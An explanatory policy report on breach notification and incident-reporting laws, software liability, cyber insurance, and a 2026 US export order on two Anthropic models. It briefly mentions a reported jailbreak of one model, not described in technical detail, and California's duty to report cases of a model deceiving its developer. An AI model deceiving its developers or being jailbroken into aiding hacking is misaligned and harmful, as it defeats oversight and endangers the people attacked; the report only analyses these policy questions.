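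No other state copied California's breach notification law until 2005. That February, the data broker ChoicePoint told about 35,000 Californians that it had sold their personal records to criminals posing as legitimate businesses. The criminals had bought records on people across the country, but only California required a notice. After attorneys general in other states demanded that their residents be notified too, ChoicePoint wrote to about 110,000 more people.

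Eight states besides California had breach laws in force by the end of 2005, and 19 more followed in 2006. The ChoicePoint breach gave legislators a simple argument for these laws, because their own constituents had nearly missed a warning that Californians received. Romanosky and colleagues also cite older research showing that legislators are more willing to pass a law once other states have tried it, and they found no sign that states with more identity theft acted sooner.

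A national company now had to follow dozens of different laws, because the customer's state of residence determined which one applied. Many companies asked Congress for a single federal law that would preempt the state laws. In 2015, 47 state attorneys general urged Congress to leave the state laws in place. Businesses were also divided, with banking groups backing a bill that would have imposed bank-style security standards on other companies and the National Retail Federation opposing it. None of the proposed federal bills became law.

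Companies may have grown used to the basic duty to disclose breaches. When the California Senate Judiciary Committee analysed SB 446, a later bill to set a 30-day deadline for notices, it had received no timely letters for or against. But the bill also let companies go past the deadline to work out the size of a breach, so they may have had little to object to.

### The effect on identity theft

Because states adopted their laws at different times, Romanosky and colleagues could compare states that had a law with states that did not yet have one. They used identity theft reports to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, grouped into six-month periods from 2002 to 2009. With 50 states and 16 periods, they had 800 observations. In simplified form, their model was:

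log(reports) = b × law + state effect + period effect + controls + error

The law variable is 1 when a state has a law in force and 0 otherwise. The state effect accounts for lasting differences between states, and the period effect for changes that affected all states at once. The controls include unemployment, income, population and other kinds of fraud. b is roughly the percentage change in reports associated with having a law.

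For example, suppose identity theft reports rise from 100 to 110 in a state that adopts a law, and from 100 to 117 in similar states without one. The estimated effect is a 6% fall, because 110 is 6% below 117, even though reports increased. Reports also rose nationally while the laws spread, from 54 per 100,000 people in 2002 to 87 in 2009.

In the published article, Romanosky and colleagues estimated that breach disclosure laws reduced identity theft by 6.1% on average. A working-paper version estimated 5.7%, with a standard error of 2 percentage points and a 95% confidence interval of 1.7% to 9.8%. The published figure may be similarly uncertain. When Romanosky and colleagues analysed the rate of identity theft reports instead of its logarithm, the fall was about 4% and only marginally significant.

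Both versions describe this as a fall in the identity theft that data breaches cause. But the FTC reports cover identity theft from every cause, including stolen wallets and stolen mail. One survey that Romanosky and colleagues cite traced 35% of identity fraud to information under businesses' control. If that is right, a 5.7% fall in all reports would require a fall of about 16% in thefts from businesses, a much bigger effect than most people would infer from the headline figure.

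Another problem is that the laws might make people more likely to report a theft. Romanosky and colleagues tried to allow for this by counting newspaper articles about identity theft in each state, and their result held up.

*Do Data Breach Notification Laws Work?* (Kesari, 2024) uses about 20 years of FTC data to compare individual provisions. It compares each state that adopted a provision with a weighted mix of other states whose earlier trends matched that state's.

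| Provision | Estimated change in identity theft reports |
|---|---|
| Basic duty to tell victims | −5.6% |
| Duty to tell a state regulator | −9.6% |
| Duty to tell credit reporting agencies | −7.7% |
| Notice required when thieves also take the key to encrypted data | −11.5% |
| Right for victims to sue | −3.4% |
| No exemption for low-risk breaches | +4.9% |

The result for the basic duty is close to that of Romanosky and colleagues, but this is weak confirmation because both used FTC reports. Telling regulators had a larger effect, perhaps because a regulator can investigate a company and order it to pay compensation, whereas many victims do nothing. According to Romanosky and colleagues, fewer than 10% of the people affected by the ChoicePoint breach used the free credit monitoring they were offered. Kesari warns that his method can't establish which mechanism was responsible.

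The increase where companies must report even low-risk breaches is surprising. One possible explanation is that people start to ignore notices when they receive too many, a danger that critics raised early on. Another is that the extra notices prompted more people to report thefts, but Kesari found little evidence for this.

Given these figures, the Investment Company Institute was probably wrong that notification would do nothing about identity theft, though the benefit is modest. Kesari concludes that a federal law that only repeated the basic duty to notify would add little and might prevent states from trying better provisions. He would prefer a federal minimum that states could exceed, and so would many opponents of AI preemption.

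### The effect on companies' security

A disclosure law could reduce identity theft by warning victims, even if companies' security stayed the same. *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Increase Firms’ Investment* (Murciano-Goroff, 2019) looked for changes in security by examining the web servers of 213,810 companies. Old server software often has known vulnerabilities, so its age is a rough measure of how careful a company is. After SB 1386, companies based in California used software that was 1.8% to 2.8% newer than it would otherwise have been, a difference of about ten days on average. For companies with the most popular websites, the difference was about a month.

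These effects are small, but updating a server is only one part of security. Murciano-Goroff cites earlier research that found hospitals in states with breach laws encrypted more of their data. *Can Shareholders Benefit from Consumer Protection Disclosure Mandates?* found that after the laws, companies became more likely to increase cybersecurity investment and investors saw the companies as less risky.

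Fear of losing customers may not explain these changes. In 2014 criminals stole 56 million card numbers from the American retailer Home Depot. *Sound and Fury, Signifying Nothing?* (Hydari, Liang and Telang, 2024) compared sales at 188 Home Depot stores within three miles of a Lowe's, its main competitor, with sales at 114 stores that had no Lowe's that close. If customers wanted to punish Home Depot, the stores near a Lowe's should have lost more sales. The paper found no such difference in the 11 weeks after the news broke, and suggested that disclosure laws may be ineffective.

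The evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. The sales estimate had a standard error of about 9%, so the data are compatible with a loss of up to roughly 16% at the stores near a competitor. The estimate for customer visits was more precise but still doesn't rule out a fall of about 5%. Companies can also fear lawsuits, fines and the cost of sending millions of letters; ChoicePoint paid $26 million in fines and fees.

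Comparing breach counts before and after a disclosure law is an unreliable test of whether the law reduces breaches, because the count usually goes up when companies have to disclose breaches they once kept secret. Studies that tried to address this problem produced contradictory results. A comparison across states found no decrease in the number or size of breaches, while an analysis of individual companies found a significant reduction. Neither had data on unreported breaches, a problem that *Estimating the size of the iceberg from its tip* (Bisogni, Asghari and Van Eeten) investigated.

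### Telling victims, regulators and governments

Suppose a hospital uses an appointment system with an undiscovered flaw, and an attacker exploits it to steal patients' records. A breach law requires the hospital to tell its patients, who can then watch for fraud. An incident-reporting law requires the hospital to tell a government agency, which may notice that other hospitals are under attack. A vulnerability-reporting law requires the company that wrote the system to tell the government about the flaw, possibly before there is a fix.

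Security practitioners have good reason to treat a duty to report breaches differently from a duty to disclose unpatched flaws. Telling a hospital's patients that someone stole their records doesn't help another attacker break in, and a report to an agency can leave out the technical details until the hospital is safe. But a description of an unpatched flaw may be nearly enough to write an exploit, and the software company's other customers remain exposed until it releases a fix.

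The EU's Cyber Resilience Act turned this problem into a political dispute. Since 11 September 2026, it has required manufacturers of connected hardware and software to report severe security incidents and flaws that attackers are already exploiting. They must send an early warning within 24 hours and more detail within 72. Companies had previously shared information about vulnerabilities mainly by choice (Werry, Kerr-Shaw and colleagues, *Get Ready*, 2026). The duty also covers some organisations that maintain open-source software, according to the *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026) from ENISA, the EU cybersecurity agency that runs the platform for receiving reports. The reporting duties began more than a year before the act's main product-security rules (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026).

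While the EU was negotiating the act, 56 experts signed an open letter against the 24-hour rule. The letter, published by the Romanian digital-rights group ApTI, welcomed the goal of getting companies to fix flaws and report incidents, but warned that dozens of agencies could end up holding a live database of unpatched flaws. EFF signed alongside experts from Google, Panasonic, Trend Micro and Citizen Lab, a research group that investigates spyware. EFF was also concerned that governments might use the flaws for their own hacking.

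Industry groups made similar objections. *Balancing risk*, from the technology companies in the Cybersecurity Tech Accord, opposed reporting unpatched flaws under both the EU act and a proposed American law. ESMIG, which represents smart-energy companies, and other trade associations asked the EU to require reports only on exploited flaws that already had a fix.

A defender of the EU rule can reply that at least one attacker already knows about any flaw it covers, and that officials who learn about the flaw early can warn hospitals or power companies to disconnect the affected software. The argument is reasonable when there is a workaround, but weaker when customers can't do without the software, because then the report mostly increases the number of people who know how to attack it.

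Lawmakers kept the 24-hour deadline but let a national response team, in exceptional circumstances, delay passing a report to its counterparts. The European Commission specified those circumstances in December 2025. During the Commission's consultation on them, the Hacking Policy Council supported delays for flaws that researchers had reported through coordinated disclosure. According to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy & Law, the council also complained that most EU countries have no law or formal policy on how governments may use information about vulnerabilities. It wanted safeguards to prevent governments from using that information for intelligence or surveillance.

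The Cybersecurity Coalition, which commented alongside the council, pointed out that a national team can stop sharing reports through the reporting platform if someone hacks it. Manufacturers must still submit their reports through it, though, and may not know about the attack.

### The SEC rule and security chiefs

In July 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US financial markets regulator, adopted a rule giving public companies four business days to disclose a material cybersecurity incident, meaning one that a reasonable investor would consider important. The four days start when the company decides that the incident is material. If a company discovers an attack on Monday the 1st and decides on Friday the 12th that it is material, it has until Thursday the 18th to disclose it.

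The company can't put off the decision unreasonably, and the US attorney general can delay disclosure to protect national security or public safety. The rule doesn't require technical details that would hinder a repair, so it avoids the main objection to the EU rule. But it makes an attack public while the company may still be fighting it. The ransomware group AlphV also used the rule against a victim in November 2023, when it complained to the SEC that MeridianLink had failed to disclose the group's attack. The disclosure deadline had not yet come into force.

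Security chiefs can be prosecuted or sued personally over disclosure. In 2016 hackers copied data on 57 million Uber users and drivers. Uber paid them $100,000 through its bug bounty program, and they agreed to keep quiet. A jury later convicted Joe Sullivan, Uber's security chief at the time, of obstructing an FTC investigation and concealing a crime. He received three years' probation. In 2023 the SEC sued the software company SolarWinds and its security chief, Tim Brown, alleging that they had misled investors about the company's security. A judge dismissed most of the claims in 2024, and the SEC dropped the rest in 2025.

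These cases help explain why most of the security chiefs in Splunk's survey worried about their own liability. But the cases aren't a reason to oppose reporting. Sullivan got into trouble for hiding a breach, and a clear duty to report can strengthen a security chief's position if the chief executive wants to keep a breach quiet. Security chiefs have most reason to fear vague deadlines, or rules that make them personally responsible for decisions that the company's lawyers and board control.

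### Reporting attacks on critical infrastructure

Congress passed the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) in 2022, but companies still don't have to comply with it. According to *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026), the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) proposed detailed rules in April 2024 and missed its October 2025 deadline to finish them. On 1 October 2026, it sent a final version to the White House, which was still reviewing it on 10 November.

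When the rule takes effect, organisations in sectors such as energy and health care will have 72 hours to report a serious incident once they reasonably believe it has happened, and 24 hours to report a ransom payment. For now, only federal civilian agencies have to report to CISA, which encourages everyone else to do so.

Incident reporting is meant to let CISA connect attacks that seem unrelated to the individual victims. Chris Butera, a CISA official, said that "one organization's detection is another's protection". Since most of the benefit goes to other organisations, voluntary reporting will probably produce too few reports.

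Most of the reported complaints about CIRCIA concern its scope and cost. Commenters asked CISA to cover fewer organisations and to align the rule with other federal requirements. CISA held more meetings with them in June 2026, and Fein, Skeath and Leslie took these as a sign of how the final rule might change (*CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, 2026). The National Cyber Director, Sean Cairncross, said officials had given "a lot of attention" to fitting the rule into existing requirements (Federal News Network, *White House cyber leader says CIRCIA will harmonize incident reporting*, 2026).

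### What AI developers must report

Under SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, developers report incidents to a government body. The EU code is voluntary, but the EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to report serious incidents, and following the code is one way to show that they comply.

| | SB 53 | RAISE Act | EU Code of Practice |
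|---|---|---|---|
| What developers report | Harm from a catastrophic risk, injury or death from stolen weights or loss of control, and some cases of a model deceiving its developer | Critical safety incidents, with definitions close to California's | Serious harm to people, property, infrastructure or fundamental rights, and serious cybersecurity breaches |
| Who receives the report | California's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in New York's Department of Financial Services | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
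| Deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm |
| What the public sees | An anonymised annual summary from 2027 | Annual reports from the office | No routine publication of reports |

The RAISE Act's duties take effect in January 2027. Its 72-hour reporting deadline is much shorter than SB 53's, but the definition of an incident can matter more than the deadline. If thieves copy a model's weights and nobody has yet been hurt, the developer should report the theft within five days under the EU code, but SB 53 doesn't require a report unless someone is killed or injured. A security practitioner would normally want to hear about the theft before anyone used the model to cause harm.

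The EU code's shortest deadline is two days, for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Developers have 10 days to report a death and 15 to report other serious harm to someone's health. These deadlines are for a first report, which the developer updates as it learns more. This helps because a company rarely knows on the second day how an attack happened.

None of the three requires a developer to notify each victim, although a breach law would still apply if someone stole users' personal data. They also give the public little information about individual incidents, so bad publicity can do little to change developers' behaviour unless someone leaks a report. Kesari's results give some reason to think that telling a regulator can work without public pressure. But state regulators had years of practice with ordinary breaches, whereas an office that receives two or three AI incident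 reports a year may struggle to spot a pattern.

The dispute over the Cyber Resilience Act suggests that practitioners would object if a legislature went further and made developers report every successful jailbreak. A software company can usually fix a reported flaw, which makes the report much less dangerous. Jailbreaks are harder to eliminate, so a government's collection of old reports could remain useful to attackers for years. Keeping the reports out of public records, as SB 53 does, would not protect them from hackers or intelligence agencies. Practitioners would have less reason to object if developers reported how many people had used a jailbreak and what harm resulted, but left out the prompt.

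## Software liability

After a breach, the company that lost the data has to notify its customers and may have to compensate them, while the company that wrote the flawed software usually pays nothing. American software makers have avoided liability for insecure products for decades, and companies that sell AI models rely on many of the same protections.

### Why the software maker rarely pays

Suppose a dentist buys a program to manage her appointments and patient records. The vendor knows the program has a flaw but takes months to fix it. Criminals use the flaw to copy 4,000 patients' records and lock the dentist out of her computers for a week. She loses $150,000 in cancelled appointments and repairs, and one patient loses $2,000 when a thief uses his details to get into his bank account.

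If the dentist wants to sue the vendor, she must first get past the licence she accepted when she installed the program. It probably disclaims any promise that the program is secure and limits what the vendor will pay if it isn't. US courts routinely enforce such terms, even when the customer could not negotiate them, according to Musser's *Software Torts and Software Contracts* (2025). If the program had been free, she would have had no contract claim at all, because courts require the user to have given something in return, as The New Republic's *The Sad State of Software Liability Law* explains.

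The patient never accepted the licence, but he still faces the economic loss rule, which generally stops people from suing over carelessness that cost them money without injuring anyone or damaging property. Courts justify the rule between strangers by the fear that one mistake could bankrupt a company. They also apply it between a buyer and a seller, who they say should settle the remedy in their contract. The rule therefore covers the dentist too, whose only recourse is a contract that gives her nothing.

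States apply the rule differently. When customers sued the retailer Target over a data breach, a federal court found that the rule did not automatically bar claims in six of the 11 states it considered. But Target, like the dentist, was the business that lost the data.

If the dentist and her patient overcome the rule, they must still prove what caused their losses. The dentist must show that the criminals got in through this flaw and not some other way, such as with a stolen password. The patient must show that the thief got his details from this breach and not from another company that may also have lost them. Musser cites a case in which parents blamed a baby monitor's software for their child's death and lost because their expert evidence about the software was inadequate.

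Finally, the vendor can blame the criminals. *Products Liability and the Internet of Insecure Things* notes that a criminal usually exploits the insecure product to cause the harm, which may limit the manufacturer's liability. Courts require some people to guard against other people's crimes. For instance, a landlord may have to protect tenants from a foreseeable attack. However, courts have not generally imposed a similar duty on software vendors.

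Software makers are more exposed to liability when someone gets hurt. Courts have allowed claims over a heart monitor that burned a patient's heart and a computer chip that made a truck stall at a junction. Policy writer Dean Ball's Hyperdimensional essay *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* also points out that no US statute protects software in general from these claims. Judges created much of the protection software makers do have, so judges could take it away.

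### The fight over UCITA

In 1999 software vendors nearly got a law that would have made their licences much harder to challenge. That July, the National Conference of Commissioners on Uniform State Laws, a body of lawyers, judges and law professors that drafts model laws for states to adopt, approved the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act (UCITA). The act treated customers who bought a program in a shop as having licensed it, and made the terms inside the box or on the screen easier to enforce.

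In *Closing Notes on UCITA*, the lawyer Kaner (1999) warned that publishers could use those terms to ban critical reviews, speed comparisons and reverse engineering (taking a program apart to see how it works). *PC Magazine* had already abandoned a comparison of databases because Oracle used its licence to refuse permission to publish the results. UCITA would have extended such restrictions to ordinary consumer software. It kept some protections for mass-market buyers, but these would probably not have covered a program designed for dentists' offices.

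In *Opposing Adoption of the Uniform Computer Information Transactions Act* (2000), IEEE-USA, a professional body of engineers with nearly 240,000 members, argued that the act would harm security. It said publishers could sell software with defects they knew about, say nothing to buyers and disclaim the resulting damage. Publishers could also forbid customers to reveal any vulnerabilities they found, and bans on reverse engineering would hinder security testing.

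UCITA also let vendors shut down a customer's software remotely after cancelling the licence. Kaner compared this to a refrigerator seller who makes customers leave the kitchen door unlocked in case he needs to repossess the refrigerator, even though a burglar could use the door too. The computer scientists Barbara Simons and Eugene Spafford gave state lawmakers the same warning, according to SecurityFocus' *The Fine Print in UCITA*.

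Microsoft, AOL and several software trade associations supported UCITA. Libraries, consumer advocates, technology professionals, retailers, manufacturers and financial companies formed a coalition against it called AFFECT, which grew to more than 60 members. The American Library Association's *UCITA 101 & 102* describes libraries' fear that licences would override the rights copyright law gives readers. Thirty-three state attorneys general also opposed the act, complaining in a letter that it would displace consumer protection laws and let sellers reveal important terms only after the customer had paid (National Association of Attorneys General, 2001).

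Insurers and large corporate customers had commercial reasons to join the opposition to UCITA. Trainor and Atkins, writing for the Society for Information Management, said that negotiating around the new rules would greatly increase many companies' costs. Insurance Journal's *UCITA Legislation Dies in Okla; NCCUSL Withdraws Resolution Before ABA* (2003) reported that the National Association of Independent Insurers expected UCITA to harm businesses and consumers.

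Only Virginia and Maryland adopted UCITA, both in 2000. Iowa, North Carolina, West Virginia and Vermont passed laws to protect their residents from contracts that applied UCITA by choosing Virginia or Maryland law. In February 2003 the commissioners asked the American Bar Association to approve the act, then withdrew the request when they saw they would probably lose. They stopped promoting the act that August. Their president, K. King Burnett, blamed "incessant politics" and opponents who offered no concrete alternatives (American Library Association, *NCCUSL Announces Decision on UCITA and Press Release*, 2003).

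Burnett's complaint was partly unfair. Kaner and Sharon Roberts, who represented independent computer consultants, had proposed banning remote shut-offs and letting vendors recover their legal fees when they went to court instead. But the alliance had no shared plan for making vendors pay for insecure software. Its members agreed that UCITA would make things worse. After they defeated it, courts in other states kept enforcing disclaimers under existing law.

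### Security practitioners on liability

Some security practitioners wanted vendors to be liable for flaws in their software. In *New National Cybersecurity Strategy*, Schneier (2023) said he had argued for this since at least 2003. The argument follows from Anderson's work on incentives. The vendor is usually the only party that can fix the software, but its customers bear most of the losses.

Others doubted that a court could apply such a rule. Chris Wysopal, then head of research at the security company @stake, said in eWeek's *Software Liability Gaining Attention* that liability required some notion of what "secure" meant, since nothing is completely secure. One answer is to make vendors liable only for flaws they should obviously have fixed. In 2020 the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which Congress created to plan a national cyber strategy, proposed liability for attacks that used known,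 unpatched vulnerabilities. The dentist's vendor would have had to pay under this rule.

Musser makes a different objection, that most proposals cover vulnerabilities but not other mistakes. In 2017 Russian-backed hackers hid the NotPetya malware in accounting software from a small Ukrainian company, Linkos Group. In 2024 the security vendor CrowdStrike released a faulty update that crashed computers around the world. Each incident caused about $10 billion in losses. Most proposals would expose Linkos to lawsuits, although it could hardly have stopped a state-backed attack. They would not make CrowdStrike liable, because no attacker was involved. A vendor liable only for vulnerabilities might also rush out security fixes that break its customers' systems.

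The distinction is even harder to apply to AI. Musser gives the example of a self-driving car that crashes because a few pieces of tape made it mistake a stop sign for a speed limit sign. The tape didn't break through any security barrier, so it is unclear whether the car had a vulnerability or just made a mistake. A court would have similar trouble classifying a jailbreak.

Musser would instead treat software development like a profession and let customers sue for malpractice, whether or not there was an attacker. To prevent ruinous claims, Musser would allow suits only from people who have a contract with the developer, or something close to one. The dentist could then sue, but her patient probably could not. His loss is the externality that liability should correct, so Musser's limit protects developers by excluding the people with the least say in which software to use.

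### The 2023 proposal to shift liability

In March 2023 the Biden administration adopted much of the practitioners' case. Its National Cybersecurity Strategy said that software companies must be "held liable when they fail to live up to the duty of care", according to Computing's *US announces far-reaching 5-point cybersecurity strategy*. Pillsbury's *Biden Administration Proposes Cyber Strategy Shift* explained that the proposed law would restrict disclaimers and give a safe harbour to companies that met certain security standards. This safe harbour would protect software makers from liability, unlike the research safe harbour, which protects testers.

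Schneier called the strategy "basically" smart but said the details would be the hard part. Legal scholars and policy analysts then spent much of their effort on what counted as reasonable security and who would certify it. Congress did not pass a liability law.

The administration had more success using its power as a customer. It required federal software suppliers to attest to their security practices, and a supplier that lied could face penalties for defrauding the government. The Trump administration has since abandoned a plan to impose stricter requirements on these suppliers, according to Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

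President Trump's cyber strategy followed in March 2026. Mayer Brown's *Trump Administration Releases Cyber Strategy for America and Related Executive Order* (2026) describes it as a departure from the 2023 plan. The strategy promises to "address liability" but doesn't specify whose. That promise appears next to one to reduce companies' compliance burdens, so it more likely means protecting companies from lawsuits than exposing them to more. Musser thought it would probably take another major attack on the government to show whether the administration would reconsider.

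### Europe's new liability rules

The European Union has gone much further. Its revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI systems, whether customers install it or use it online. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, and a 1985 directive still governs earlier products.

A claimant has to prove that the product was defective, that she suffered damage, and that the defect caused the damage. She doesn't have to prove that the company was careless. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, and they presume a defect if it refuses or if the product didn't meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a claimant may only need to show that a defect, or its link to the damage, is likely. The company can then try to prove otherwise.

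| Obstacle | United States | EU directive |
|---|---|---|
| Licence disclaimer | Courts usually enforce it against the customer | It cannot exclude or limit the maker's liability |
| Purely financial loss | The claimant usually can't recover it | The directive doesn't cover it |
| Proof of cause | The claimant must prove it | The claimant must prove it, but courts can presume it in some cases |
| A criminal's part in the harm | It may prevent the maker's liability | It doesn't reduce the maker's liability |

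The directive removes or lowers most of the obstacles in the dentist's case, but neither she nor her patient could use it to recover their losses. Only individuals can claim, and only for death, injury, damage to private property, or the destruction or corruption of private data. The dentist's losses are business losses, and the patient lost only money. He might have a claim against the dentist under EU data-protection law if she had failed to protect his records. But if the criminals had deleted the penicillin allergy from his file and the dentist's prescription had then made him ill, he could claim from the software's maker under the directive.

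A company can defend itself by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the scientific and technical knowledge at the time. AI developers may rely on this defence when a model does something unexpected, though EU countries can choose to remove it. Developers can't defend themselves by arguing that the product was safe at release if they caused the defect through an update or failed to supply a necessary security update.

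Under the directive, customers' contracts don't determine which company an injured person can sue. If a defect in a health app's AI model causes the app to give dangerous advice, the injured person may be able to sue both the app's maker and the model developer. A deployer that substantially modifies a model outside the developer's control can become liable as a manufacturer.

The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. The volunteers who maintained OpenSSL could not have been liable for Heartbleed under this rule, but a company that sold a router containing OpenSSL could have been liable for injury or damage the flaw caused. It is less clear how courts will treat free model weights from a developer that also sells access to the same model.

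The Cyber Resilience Act adds duties that apply before anyone is harmed. From 11 December 2027, makers of connected hardware and software must design their products securely, ship them without known exploitable vulnerabilities, and provide security updates, normally for at least five years. Fines for the most serious violations can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The act exempts non-commercial open-source software. Organisations such as foundations that support open-source projects for commercial use have lighter duties and do not face fines. The act also excludes most stand-alone online services, so the liability directive may cover a chatbot on a website even if the act does not.

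The European Commission also proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022. It would have helped people who had to prove fault to win their claims. Courts could have ordered companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems and, in some cases, presumed that a company's fault had caused a system's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it planned to withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. The European Parliament declined to challenge the decision, according to Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions*.

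The proposal would have helped someone rejected for a job by a biased hiring system, because the Product Liability Directive does not cover discrimination or lost wages on their own. That person now has to rely on discrimination law and national liability rules. EU countries therefore have strong rules for physical harm from AI but weaker rules for many of the harms that consumer and labour groups already complain about.

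### Cyber insurance as a test

Supporters of liability often expect that developers who had to pay for harm would buy insurance, and that insurers would charge careless companies more. American officials had similar hopes for cyber insurance in 2012, when the Department of Homeland Security held a meeting on how to expand the market.

In *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI*, Schwarcz and Wolff (2025) argue that the hope failed. Insurers had little data on attacks, and attackers kept changing their methods. Insurers also relied on questionnaires, which might show that a company used encryption but not how well. Most insurers ended up basing prices on a company's revenue and industry.

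A hypothetical retailer expects to lose $60,000 a year to breaches. Spending $30,000 on better security would reduce that expected loss to $20,000. An insurer covers all losses for a premium equal to the expected loss plus $10,000 for its own costs and profit.

| Arrangement | Yearly cost without better security | Yearly cost with better security |
|---|---|---|
| No insurance | $60,000 | $50,000 |
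| Premium based on the retailer's size | $70,000 | $100,000 |
| Premium based on the retailer's risk | $70,000 | $60,000 |

If the premium is based on its size, the retailer saves $30,000 by doing nothing. Real policies leave policyholders to cover some of their own losses, so the incentive is rarely this bad. But insurance can make a company less careful if the insurer can't tell whether the company has improved its security.

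Trout (2026) replies in *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* that cyber insurers have improved. Many now scan their customers' systems continuously and require measures such as multi-factor authentication (a second proof of identity besides a password). Even a premium based on a company's size rises as the company expands a risky activity. Trout works for a company that insures AI, though he did the research before joining and without its funding.

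Trout also points to nuclear power. In the 1970s insurers estimated that a serious incident would happen about once every 400 reactor-years, which turned out to be roughly right. A government report had estimated once every 20,000. For a country with 100 reactors, that is the difference between an incident every four years and one every 200. Nuclear insurers were unusually influential, however, because they worked through dedicated pools and inspected the plants themselves. He suggests that AI developers form a similar pool and insure one another.

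AI insurers don't have that access yet. CSIS's *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* says that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. It adds that cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature and still lacks a good way to verify controls. Trout's account is more optimistic, but they could both be right, because scanning can find an exposed server without showing whether staff follow their own security policy. *AI Insurance Won't Save You*, a security practitioner's post on the Shostack + Friends Blog, goes further and predicts that no customer will ever receive a payout from AI insurance, which seems unlikely.

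The history of cyber insurance is an imperfect test of developer liability because the early customers were mostly retailers and other companies that held personal data, and the makers of their software rarely faced claims. The largest AI companies also may not need an outside insurer. Trout notes that Google and Microsoft already insure themselves through subsidiaries, so an insurer's crude pricing wouldn't weaken their incentives. Liability could still influence them directly, at least for losses they could afford.

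The evidence is stronger against relying on liability alone. Trout reports that after some breaches, insurers' lawyers have stopped outside investigators from sharing their findings with the victim, to avoid creating evidence of negligence. This may reduce what the company pays in court but make another breach more likely. Schwarcz and Wolff want regulators to require incident reports, audits and tests instead of waiting for insurers. Trout is more hopeful about insurers, but he also wants transparency rules to make it harder for companies to hide damaging incidents.

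### Developers, deployers and security staff

Companies that use flawed software bear many of its costs even when nobody sues them. In 2021, researchers found a severe vulnerability in Log4j, a free program that most cloud servers used to record their activity. Musser cites a review that found one US federal agency spent 33,000 hours dealing with it, about a year of full-time work for 16 people. Customers usually bear repair costs like these, so a new right to sue over attacks might not pay for any of that time.

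AI developers' disclaimers can put deployers in the same position, and Schneier and Sanders's proposal to hold deployers responsible for their AI agents would add to deployers' costs. OpenAI's preferred Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have gone further than an ordinary disclaimer by protecting developers from claims by people who had never accepted their terms.

Deployers therefore have good reason to want developers to share liability, but large ones may care less about a new law. Kaner observed that big customers could negotiate better software contracts while small businesses could not. A bank might persuade a model developer to cover its losses, whereas the dentist would have to accept the standard terms. Ball suggests letting AI systems negotiate individual contracts that divide the risk, in exchange for protecting developers from lawsuits. That could help the dentist, and Ball would allow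 the contracts to compensate outsiders. But the dentist's patient would take no part in the negotiation and would lose his right to sue the developer.

Security practitioners have different interests in liability because some of them make software. A hospital's security chief would benefit if her suppliers had to pay for their mistakes, while CrowdStrike's staff work for a supplier that could face enormous claims. But practitioners' positions don't depend only on who employs them. IEEE-USA represented software engineers, some of whom presumably worked for vendors that would have gained from UCITA, yet it opposed the act. Its objections concerned security testing and hidden flaws, which practitioners deal with wherever they work.

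## The June 2026 export order on Anthropic's models

In June 2026 the US government used export law to cut off access to an AI model for the first time. Security practitioners and the model's developer, Anthropic, both opposed the order, and the government withdrew it within three weeks.

### From voluntary testing to a shutdown

On 2 June President Trump ordered officials to design a voluntary testing scheme within 60 days. Under the scheme, developers could give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before sharing them with other trusted partners (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026). The order expressly gave officials no authority to create a mandatory licence.

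A week later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), both used the same underlying model, but Fable had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking and went on general sale. Mythos had fewer safeguards and was available only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for securing important software.

Amazon, which has invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, tested Fable and told Anthropic that it had found a jailbreak. On 11 June, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials during a call about something else. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that the officials encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. Jassy also told Bessent that he was worried about the hacking abilities of other companies' models. At least five more companies contacted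 officials that evening and the next morning, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick requiring it to get a licence before letting any foreign national, anywhere in the world, use either model. This included foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its customers' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had shut off both models for everyone.

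On 26 June Lutnick let a list of approved organisations use Mythos, and on 30 June he withdrew all the controls. Anthropic restored Fable the next day with a stricter filter, which it said blocked the reported jailbreak in over 99% of cases. The filter also interrupted harmless coding and debugging more often than before, which made Fable less useful to defenders.

### What the government and Anthropic said

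| | Government | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| The reported jailbreak | David Sacks, a Trump adviser, said it made a "cyber weapon" usable | It was narrow, and other public models could produce the same results |
| The chance to fix it | Sacks said Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model | A company source said officials gave it 90 minutes to withdraw the models and no details of the threat |
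| Testing before release | A source close to the government said Anthropic hadn't taken the release seriously enough | The government had helped test Fable's safeguards, and a source said it had approved the release |
| Why only these models | An official said no other model had reached the level of Mythos | If the government applied the same standard to everyone, new releases would stop |

The two sides disagree about when they started talking. An official told Axios that the administration spent hours early on Friday trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw Fable. The company's source said the call with the 90-minute deadline came at 1 p.m. A White House official quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* called the controls "a last resort after begging them for hours". Most of these people spoke anonymously, and all had reason to blame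 the other side.

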